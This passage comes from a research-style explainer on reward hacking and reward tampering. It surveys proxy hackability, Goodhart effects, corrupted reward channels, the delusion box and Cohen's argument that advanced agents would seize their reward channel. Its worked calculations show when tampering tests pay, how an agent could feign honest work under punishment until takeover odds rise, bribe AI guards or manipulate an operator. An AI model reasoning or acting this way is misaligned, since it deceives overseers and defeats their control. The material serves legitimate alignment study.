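In other words, switching from π′ to π looks better by the proxy but is actually worse. The definition applies whatever causes the discrepancy, so it covers both gaming and tampering. Skalse and colleagues call the line between the two "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could penalise every form of tampering if the state recorded its effects.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns a reward of 1, and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0. The owner values the first plan at 1 and the second at 2, so the proxy is hackable. Suppose instead that the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A plan with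 a higher proxy reward than another cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and if the other plan includes the kitchen, that can at most make up the difference for the owner.

A proxy can also be hackable if it rewards the right rooms in the wrong proportions. A proxy that values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen's true value is 3, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen even though their combined true value is only 2.5.

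The unhackable cases depend on the robot never acting at random. Under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, a robot that has a 10% chance of cleaning the attic each day and does nothing else has a higher expected reward than a robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day (0.1 against 0). But its expected true reward is lower (0.1 against 1).

A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless one of these conditions holds,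 some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because small changes are still possible within those sets.

For a finite list of policies, however, such as all the deterministic ones, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in the proof by adding a condition that excludes lists whose visit frequencies all lie on a single line. It also defines a parallel problem for world models, in which a model ranks two policies in the opposite of their true order. Even for a finite list of policies, a safe but imperfect world model may not exist.

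A hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to bad behaviour. The definition requires only that the proxy misranks one pair of policies, and Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but this omission is harmless because the robot has no realistic chance of doing so. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it fully produces a worse policy than the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of such proxies, so that success doesn't depend on the flaws of any single one.

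### What happens when an agent optimises a proxy harder

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. They drew a true reward function at random, made a series of proxies at increasing distances from it, and optimised each proxy progressively harder, from random behaviour up to the best policy for that proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell.

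For example, suppose the apricot arm can spend its day idling, placing real apricots, which earns 4 presses an hour, or placing wax ones, which earns 5 because they are quicker to handle. It begins by idling all day. Following the steepest increase in presses, it replaces every three hours of idling with one hour of placing real apricots and two of placing wax ones, so at first the owner gets more real apricots. When the idle time runs out, the arm is earning about 4.7 presses an hour and placing about 1.3 real apricots an hour. It can then earn more only by replacing real apricots with wax ones, so the rate of presses climbs to 5 an hour and the number of real apricots falls to zero.

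In general, the possible visit frequencies form a many-sided solid, and each reward function defines a direction through it. While the agent is inside the solid, it can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along that face instead, and the new direction may lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues show that each successive stretch of the steepest path raises the proxy by less for the same amount of change in behaviour. Later stretches point further from the proxy's direction, so the true return is more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

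They also derive a rule for stopping training early. The designer sets an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and the rule halts training once the proxy is rising too slowly to guarantee that the true return isn't falling. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the designer assumed.

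These results give a reason to expect worse failures as capability rises, because a stronger optimiser optimises the proxy further. A proxy that worked well for a weak agent may mislead a strong one, and the early improvement may persuade designers to trust it. The true reward can also fall abruptly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which it rose with the proxy and then collapsed, and a study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. These figures do not measure how often real systems fail, since the researchers chose the proxies and the environments. Karwowski and colleagues also found that a fall was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

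Greater capability can also give an agent new actions. Karwowski and colleagues don't cover this effect because they keep each environment fixed, but a toy problem on Arbital isolates it. Early in training, a limit on the size of the agent's outputs holds certain variables in the environment at zero, and while they stay there the reward matches the goal perfectly. When the designer lifts the limit, the agent can change those variables and obtain reward more easily without achieving the goal. The early data would not distinguish an agent that will keep pursuing the goal from one that will switch to the easier way of getting reward.

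### True reward, observed reward and corruption

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward, as *REALab* (2020) points out. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They added a corruption function C to the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent receives only the observed reward, R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)). Their example is a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1, and elsewhere it leaves the reward unchanged. Unlike random noise, this error doesn't average out over repeated visits.

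A four-state version of the apricot machine shows how corrupted rewards affect learning. In the first three states, the plate is empty, holds an apricot or holds a nectarine. In the fourth, the plate is empty and the machine has taped the button down. The true reward is 1 for the apricot and 0 in every other state. The observed reward is the same except in the taped-button state, where it is 1. The machine can move freely between the states and stay in any of them.

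In a second possible world, the owner wants the opposite, so the true rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, but a faulty channel still shows the machine 0, 1, 0 and 1. The machine can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. At every step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so over ten steps they add up to 10. If it stays with the apricot, it gets 10 in the first world and 0 in the second. Whatever it does, it gets 5 or less in at least one world, where a machine given the true rewards would get 10.

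Everitt and colleagues generalise this argument in an impossibility theorem. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy for its world would. If the true reward and the corruption could each be any function, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any agent could have. The result depends mostly on allowing every possible function, and they call it unsurprising, but it shows that learning from corrupt rewards requires some assumption about the corruption.

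Assuming that only a few states are corrupt may not be enough to show an agent which rewards are true. Suppose the apricot machine is told that at most one of its four states is corrupt. The observed rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1 could all be true, or any one of them could be wrong, which leaves five possibilities. The apricot and the taped button are each worth 1 in four of the five. Unless the machine starts with some reason to treat the taped button's reward as less reliable, it has no basis for choosing the apricot over the button.

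Corrupt rewards limit how much an agent gains by treating reward as evidence about its goal instead of as the definition of that goal. Everitt and colleagues compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that tries to infer the true reward and maximise that. They made the task easy by limiting the number of corrupt states, making high rewards plentiful, and letting the agent go anywhere and stay there. Even so, they constructed cases in which both agents do almost as badly as possible. With 100 potentially corrupt states, each agent's long-run loss is 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. The second agent does badly because it can't tell which evidence is corrupt, even though it has no incentive to corrupt the evidence itself.

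Choosing at random among states with high observed rewards can reduce the damage. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles, with several goal tiles that had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile that had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward averaged 0.924, while its true reward averaged 0.0092. Agents that picked at random among the tiles with high observed rewards had an average true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, though results varied widely between runs. This method works only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

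### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the reward signal there is corrupt, the agent has no other evidence about the state's true reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the rewards of other states.

Suppose the observer also looks at pictures of all four situations, wherever the apricot machine is, and sends a verdict on each through the button. While the tape is on, every verdict arrives as 1. The table shows what the machine receives.

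| Machine's current state | Verdict on empty plate | Verdict on apricot | Verdict on nectarine | Verdict on taped button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty plate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Apricot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nectarine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taped button | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine receives only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which reads 0, 1, 0, 1. With the full table, it can compare the rows. Three of them agree, and if the fourth were right, all three would have to be corrupt. Given that at most one state is corrupt, the machine can infer that the true rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the taped button is worthless.

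Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If q is 1, an agent without a safe state needs at least three, because with only two, an accurate report and a corrupt one could tie. A safe state might be a laboratory where engineers have checked the equipment and a person carefully evaluates what the agent did elsewhere.

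Decoupled feedback works only if errors depend on where the agent is rather than on what the supervisor is judging. If the supervisor mistakes nectarines for apricots, nectarines get a reward of 1 from every state, so voting can't correct the mistake. The agent must also be able to leave the corrupt state and reach one where the channel works. If the tape stays on wherever the agent goes, all the feedback is 1. Decoupled feedback can therefore expose a local fault in the button, the wiring or the memory, but not a fake that always fools the supervisor or a lasting takeover of the channel.

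## Why an agent that models the world may aim at the reward channel

A machine that learns by trial and error must happen to tamper with its reward before training can reinforce the tampering. An agent with a world model can find a way to tamper by planning. If the apricot machine's world model covers the observer, the button and the wires, the plan with the highest predicted return may be to act on them directly and bypass the plate.

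### Early versions of the argument

The first versions of this argument were about AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every possible environment program. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Daniel Dewey generalised the point in 2011. According to *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, he showed that AIXI-like agents will find and modify the parts of their environment that generate their rewards. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers reinforcement learning as a way of giving a machine values. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) cites the book for the prediction that a sufficiently intelligent reward learner would behave as intended only until it could gain decisive control of its reward channel.

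Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, point out that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so AIXI will probably come to believe it. If some course of action would then let AIXI take over the key and keep control of it, AIXI would find and follow that course. The paper calls this "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

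Soares traces the problem to goals defined by what an agent observes. He describes an agent that watches a video stream and gets reward only when smiling human faces appear in it. If the agent is good enough at getting reward, it will very likely put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and act to keep it there. Making the camera more difficult to fool makes this harder to do but doesn't remove the incentive. The designers also can't guarantee that doing the intended task is the easiest way to get the reward, because there will be methods they never thought of. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit and instead produced one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

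### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), compared four idealised agents to see which would deceive themselves if they could. They split the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the real world, and a "delusion box" between that world and the agent. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a small program to the box. The inner environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged.

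The reinforcement learning agent programs the box to replace its reward with 1. It doesn't know at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau calculate that it will use the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.6, that threshold is about 71%. The bound is cautious because it assumes that if there is no box, the agent gets nothing by trying to use one and a perfect reward by behaving normally.

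The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. Its designers instead give it a function that returns 1 when its observations show that it has achieved a particular goal, and the value of success halves with each extra step it takes. Suppose achieving the goal would take ten steps, while the box could display the right observations in three. The agent then prefers the box if it assigns a probability above 1/128, or about 0.8%, to the box existing. Removing the reward signal therefore doesn't help if the function that replaces it still depends only on observations.

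The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to output something predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, has a reason to leave the box alone, because output that the agent wrote itself gives it no information about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements supported by arguments, not as theorems, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an optimal version that already knows its true environment. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, but a supervisor would have no obvious way to set such an agent a task.

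In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always sets its observed reward to 0. An optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box then gets a reward of 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 otherwise, so it acts just like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It overwrites only the reward, so it can still see threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can't, because they have to replace everything they observe. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

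### A box, a camera and six premises

The arguments above all assume an agent that wants a certain input. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) extends the problem to an agent that learns its goal from its observations, treating reward as evidence of what the goal is. The paper concludes that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to indicate that they like something about the world, the agent may infer that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can prove it wrong.

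Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box with a screen that shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, so a badly chosen reward function cannot explain the problem that follows. A camera points at the screen, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

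Two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has ever received. On the distal hypothesis, reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. The two have always been the same, so the agent's past experience can't tell it which hypothesis to prefer. The argument then needs six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen compares it to a player who gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, and who has to work out early what scores points.
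2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will give up a little reward now for information that could bring more later.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible.

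The first four premises lead to an experiment. Cohen says the distal and proximal hypotheses are equally correct until something comes between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.3 and the agent slips a sheet of paper marked 0.9 in front of the camera, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.3 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9. The test could not have favoured the distal hypothesis, because the equipment passes on whatever number the camera records.

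The experiment is decisive only for an agent that treats every number it receives as its reward. An agent that allowed for faulty readings could dismiss the 0.9 as an error and keep believing that the box determines its reward. It would then need another way to tell which readings to trust, a problem that corrupted rewards create for any learner.

The last two premises explain why the agent would be dangerous and not just curious. Once it adopts the proximal hypothesis, the agent tries to keep a 1 in view of the camera for as long as possible. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans", and so would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

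The podcast's hosts asked why the agent would go to such lengths when it could change a line of its own code or overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen replied that this would work only until someone noticed and switched it off. To get the highest long-term return, the agent would still have to deal with the people who might switch it off.

How far the agent would go to protect its reward depends on how much future reward it counts. Suppose it already gets a reward of 1 at every step, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. Cutting that chance to one in ten million adds at most 0.00009 to its expected reward over the next 100 steps, but up to 900 over the next billion. An agent that counts only the next 100 steps would accept the extra safety if it could get it without giving up any reward, but it would have little reason to risk any of its present reward on a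 vast construction project.

### When a test is worth its cost

A rational planner runs the experiment if the possible gain outweighs the reward it gives up. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and honest work earns 0.6 per step, or 60 in total. Tampering earns 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, and the agent can find out which by tampering for one step. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the proximal hypothesis.

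If the hypothesis is true, an agent that runs the test earns 1 on the first step and carries on tampering, for a total of 100. If it is false, the agent earns nothing on the first step and goes back to honest work for the other 99, for a total of 59.4. The expected total is

100p + 59.4(1 − p) = 59.4 + 40.6p.

This is more than 60 when p is greater than 0.6/40.6, or about 1.5%, so an agent that is 98% sure that its reward depends on the real state of the world should still run the test.

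The threshold is so low because the agent can switch back after one step, so it risks a reward of only 0.6 for a possible gain of 40. If it had to commit to either 100 steps of honest work or 100 steps of tampering, the proximal hypothesis would have to be more than 60% likely before tampering had the higher expected reward.

Some tests can't be undone, and supervisors can punish an agent for trying them. The table shows how these consequences change the result.

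| Consequence of the test | Total if the proximal hypothesis is true | Total if it is false | The test pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent loses one step of honest work | 100 | 59.4 | 1.5% |
| If tampering fails, the supervisor also withholds 10 of later reward | 100 | 49.4 | 21% |
| If tampering fails, all later reward stops | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| The supervisor switches the agent off after the test, whatever the result | 1 | 0 | Never |

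The third row covers tests that break the equipment and supervisors who shut down an agent after a failed attempt to tamper. Even with this severe penalty, the test is worthwhile for an agent that thinks the proximal hypothesis is comfortably more likely than not. The penalty applies only if tampering fails, because an agent that controls what the camera sees can also hide a reduced reward from itself. The last row is the only one in which the supervisor can still end the agent's reward after successful tampering, and there the test is never worth running.

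Cohen expects there to be tests that give up little reward, because a very intelligent agent can usually think of one. The agent may not need to run a test at all. Suppose the apricot machine's observer accidentally leans on the button while the plate is empty. The machine's camera shows no apricot, but the reward arrives, so the machine learns that reward depends on the button without having done anything a supervisor could punish.

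### A bias towards the distal hypothesis

An agent won't run the test if it begins almost certain that the distal hypothesis is true. Cohen accepts that a chess program, for example, would take that hypothesis for granted. "I get reward when I win" is simpler than the alternative, which has to include a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and some way of making that computer register a win that never happened. A program that can only move pieces would also struggle to devise an experiment.

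We can calculate the bias needed for an agent that, like AIXI, weights hypotheses by simplicity, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description. If these are the only two hypotheses and 100 steps remain, a proximal hypothesis that takes 7 more bits to describe than the distal one falls below the 1.5% threshold. With a million steps left, the threshold is about 0.00015%, and a 20-bit difference is enough. The chess program's bias is surely much larger than that.

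But an agent that runs a business or a laboratory already needs a detailed model of cameras, computers and people. Once it has that model, picking out the camera takes about as many bits as picking out the box, and the bias may disappear or even favour the camera. Cohen therefore treats this premise as dependent on the agent's surroundings and on how people deliver its reward. The premise fails for narrow systems and becomes more plausible as an agent's work involves more of the world.

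Designers might try to create the bias in training. One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the message would have to reach the agent through some signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. He thought that enough such exceptions might make the proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and he wanted people to investigate this.

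But a hypothesis about a later point in the channel could avoid the extra complexity. If the software discards rewards that people mark as invalid, then the hypothesis "reward is the number stored in memory" needs no exceptions.

Even if the bias worked, the agent would still maximise whatever is at the far end of the channel. In Cohen's example, that is a box that is always right. No such box exists, and any real substitute would give the agent an imperfect proxy to pursue. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that pursuing a fixed objective of this sort tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is sufficiently capable, whether or not it interferes with its reward channel.

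### Short horizons and sealed rooms

The value of a test also depends on how long the agent has to use the result. With N steps left and the same rewards as before, testing is worthwhile when p is above 0.6/(0.4N + 0.6). The threshold is 13% for ten steps, 23% for five, and 60% for one. Taking over the camera permanently would also take time that a short-sighted agent doesn't have. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as he describes, and points out that such agents are already in use.

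Cohen is more cautious about how short the agent's time horizon must be. An agent that cares only about the next hour's reward can't gain much control in that hour. But suppose a clock signals the end of the hour, and the agent could disable it within an hour and a half. Cohen says designers should then ask how long it takes to break a clock, which is a far less reassuring question than how long it takes to seize control of the world.

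In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues combined a short horizon with a physical barrier. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises only the reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward, so it gains nothing by influencing what happens outside. It can still learn from every earlier episode, because planning only for the current episode doesn't limit the past data it can use.

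The paper proves that BoMAI learns to collect reward at least as well as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. It also shows that BoMAI's world model eventually reflects that interfering outside the room has no effect on BoMAI's reward, but this result depends on an assumption that the researchers could only probe with experiments. The algorithm needs far too much computing power to run.

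BoMAI's design removes the incentive to take over the world, but the operator's judgement is still part of the reward channel. The agent could flatter or manipulate the operator into giving rewards it hasn't earned. Cohen concedes this, calling it bad but "not a disaster", since the harm would be limited to one person's mind. Under this design, people outside can also benefit only from what the operator has understood and takes out of the room.

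### Whether lasting control is possible

The podcast's hosts suggested tamper-proof wiring as a precaution. Cohen replied that his argument already allows for interfering with the reward being very hard. He assumes only that some sequence of actions available to an agent in the real world would achieve lasting control, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would find it. He doesn't describe such a sequence. The hosts pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is difficult. The premise that an advanced agent could gain lasting control depends on a judgement about what much greater intelligence could do, and the box and the camera add no support for it.

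Supervisors might use other AI agents as guards. Cohen thinks this fails if the guards are also reward maximisers, because they too would take control of their own rewards if they could. A more advanced agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them permanently if the guards didn't raise the alarm. Cohen says this "isn't complicated game theory", because the guards would be turning down everything they want if they refused. He is equally doubtful about giving two agents opposite goals so that each blocks the other. If both act mainly by persuading people, the balance ends as soon as people stop trusting one of them.

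The bribe works only on guards that meet the same premises. A promise of permanent reward would have little appeal to a guard that counts only the next few rewards, and no appeal to one that isn't trying to maximise reward.

### Whether game-playing learners are a guide

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, based a version of the argument on the program DeepMind trained to play Atari games, which could affect nothing outside the game. He suggested that a much better learner with access to the real world could set its reward sensor to report the maximum and then avoid being shut down or repaired. Such a learner might not be able to do this until it was quite sophisticated, so it could become dangerous in use after looking safe in testing.

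In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore calls this extrapolation unwarranted. He accepts that reinforcement learning works where the reward is clear and the behaviour is short and simple, but disputes that it could control an entire intelligent agent, whose plans may last for years. He argues that behaviourist psychologists tried for decades to explain human thought in terms of rewarded actions, but kept adding mechanisms to the theory until those mechanisms, rather than the rewards, provided all of the explanation. By the 1960s, psychologists had given up on the approach. He also claims that the computing power required grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. By his estimate, a learner that could get by in the world as well as a rat would need more than all the processing power on Earth.

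The estimate now looks wrong, since developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software and solve mathematics problems, which no rat can do. Commenters on the essay had also objected that he was attacking only one mechanism, in which an agent tries actions at random and repeats those that are rewarded. The term "reinforcement learning" now covers any method of choosing actions to get more reward, including predicting the long-term consequences of each action and picking the best. Cohen's premises describe an agent that chooses actions in this last way, and they don't depend on how it is built.

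Loosemore's answer was that if "reinforcement learning" is broad enough to include sophisticated systems that take account of rewards in flexible ways, designers could easily give such a system checks and balances that stop it from interfering with its sensors. He compares the system to a teenager who could avoid taking out the rubbish by redefining "rubbish", but learns that such cheating ends badly. The comparison works only if somebody catches the cheat, but Cohen's agent tampers only when it expects to get away with it.

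Part of Loosemore's objection still holds. Language models learn from predicting text as well as from reward, so their success at difficult tasks doesn't show that reward governs all their behaviour. A capable system might be trained with reward without becoming a planner that seeks it, and whether training produces such planners is a separate question from what they would do.

### Punishing attempts to tamper

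If supervisors penalise the agent whenever they see it trying to control its reward, reinforcement learning should make such attempts less common. Soares accepts that this may work for a time. But he argues that once the agent concluded that humans control the reward channel, it would "act to mollify the programmers" while it looked for a decisive advantage over them. If it were intelligent enough, it might eventually take the channel from them and keep it.

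A calculation supports his argument. Suppose the agent is already sure of the proximal hypothesis and honest work still earns 0.6 a step. Taking control would earn 1 a step, but a failed attempt would end all later reward. If an attempt would succeed with probability s, trying now earns an average of s for each remaining step. The agent should therefore work honestly until s is above 60%, however many steps are left. Suppose 100 steps remain, s is 10% now, and the agent expects it to reach 90% after 50 steps. Trying at once earns 10 on average, and honest work throughout earns 60. Working honestly for 50 steps and then making the attempt earns an average of 30 + 45, or 75, so for those 50 steps the agent behaves exactly like one that would never tamper.

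Raising the reward for honest work delays the attempt. An agent that earns 0.95 per step from honest work should wait until it is more than 95% sure of success. In the example above it would never try, because its chance of success is at most 90%. However, a reward for honest work that is below the maximum does not deter an agent that is certain to succeed.

Soares's reply depends on several assumptions. The agent must have worked out who controls its reward without giving itself away, perhaps from accidents like the observer leaning on the button. It must value distant reward enough to make a delayed takeover worthwhile. It must also expect its chances to improve. If supervisors strengthen their safeguards as fast as the agent gains ability, s may never pass the threshold, and honest work remains the best plan. Finally, the supervisors must be unable to see the agent's plans, so that they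 can penalize visible attempts but not intentions the agent hasn't acted on.

The reply also depends on punishment leaving the agent's aim unchanged. This is true of AIXI by definition, since AIXI treats a penalty as one more observation about its environment and keeps maximising the same quantity. When a neural network is trained, however, each penalty changes the network itself. The network might learn to avoid tampering in general, or only the kinds of tampering that supervisors notice.

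If all the assumptions hold, an agent's clean record is weak evidence of what it will do later. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that he doubts that moderately advanced agents would cause smaller versions of the same disaster, since people would shut them down and the agents would expect this. But that restraint requires an agent to judge its chances of success accurately. An agent that thought its chances were 70% when they were really 10% would try early, and nine times out of ten its supervisors would find out.

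## Agents designed to pursue what the reward stands for

The agents that take over their reward channels in these arguments all maximise the number the channel delivers. Several researchers have instead proposed agents that treat reward as evidence about what the supervisor wants, or that score the outcomes they predict rather than the reward they expect to receive. Each design removes some reasons for tampering but leaves others.

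### Value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain about its own goal. It has a pool of possible utility functions, each of which gives a number to a complete history of actions and observations. LessWrong's *value learning*, an entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, compares the agent to AIXI, with the difference that it also weighs the possible utility functions by their probability. The value of an action a is

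V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h).

The first sum covers every complete history h that could follow the action, each weighted by its probability. The second covers every utility function U in the pool, each weighted by the probability that it is the right one, given h.

The post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose the drone assigns a 70% probability to the customer being at work, and a delivery has a value of 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong one. Flying straight to the workplace then has an expected value of 0.7. If the drone can find out where the customer is, and doing so subtracts 0.05, checking first has an expected value of 0.95. A value learner therefore has a reason to find out what people want, whereas a reward maximiser has one only when finding out brings more reward.

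The difficulty lies in P(U | h), the rule that turns experience into beliefs about the goal. The agent's actions help determine h, so they also help determine which utility function it uses. If the drone's rule counts any message that appears to come from the customer as genuine, the drone can send itself a message asking for delivery to whichever address is closer. A better rule would give no weight to messages the drone wrote itself, but the formula doesn't include one.

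### Learning a utility function from the reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, filled this gap with a specific rule. Their agent takes one action, which leads to a state s and a reward r, and it discards every utility function that doesn't assign r to s. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s), summed over all s, r and u.

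B contains the agent's predictions about states and rewards, and C contains its beliefs about the true utility function.

This rule doesn't prevent tampering by itself. Suppose the apricot machine assigns a 2/3 probability to its owner wanting an apricot on the plate and a 1/3 probability to the owner wanting the plate empty. Putting an apricot there has an expected utility of 2/3. If the machine instead left the plate empty and taped the button down, the reward would be 1, which rules out the apricot hypothesis. The machine would conclude that the owner wanted an empty plate and that it had succeeded, so taping the button down has an expected utility of 1. The same thing happens in general, because every utility function that survives the update assigns the state a utility of exactly r, the reward received. The agent's expected utility therefore always equals its expected reward, and it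 behaves just like a reward maximiser.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict the agent's choice of actions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that could result, the probability it assigns to receiving each reward equals the probability it assigns to that reward being the state's true utility.

| Plan | Predicted chance of a reward of 1 | Chance that the owner values the plate at 1 | Value | Allowed? |
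|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot, button untouched | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Empty plate, button untouched | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Apricot, button taped | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | No |
| Empty plate, button taped | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | No |

The designers only have to compare two probabilities, so they don't need to list the forms of tampering or recognise tape in the machine's world model. Everitt and Hutter compare the principle to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, although seeing milk should. They prove that under this restriction the reward drops out of the formula, which becomes Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), and the agent gains nothing by changing its evidence.

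Another test placed the agent in a toy world with five situations and a reward sensor that could be intact, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. A reward maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at 3. In most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with an intact sensor.

The proof covers only a single action and a single reward, and it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the utility function match its reward predictions whenever the sensor works. In the toy world, the agent derived those beliefs from two states that the experimenters knew to be intact. A designer of a real system would have to find such states and a suitable list of possible utility functions. The restriction also permits some tampering. For example, a device that replaced the reward with a 1 at random, two-thirds of the time, would pass the test whenever there was an apricot on the plate, although the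 agent would have no reason to install it.

A simpler agent could maximise expected utility according to whatever it currently believes about the goal. Everitt and Hutter reject this design for agents that act repeatedly, because such an agent would try to avoid learning. Any new evidence could change what its future self pursues.

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

An agent with an ordinary reward function faces a similar choice: it can judge its plans by its current reward function or by the one it will have later. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues trace one solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation.

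They explain it with a causal influence diagram, in which squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximises, and circles are everything else. An arrow from one shape to another means the first can affect the second. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. The diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible effect.

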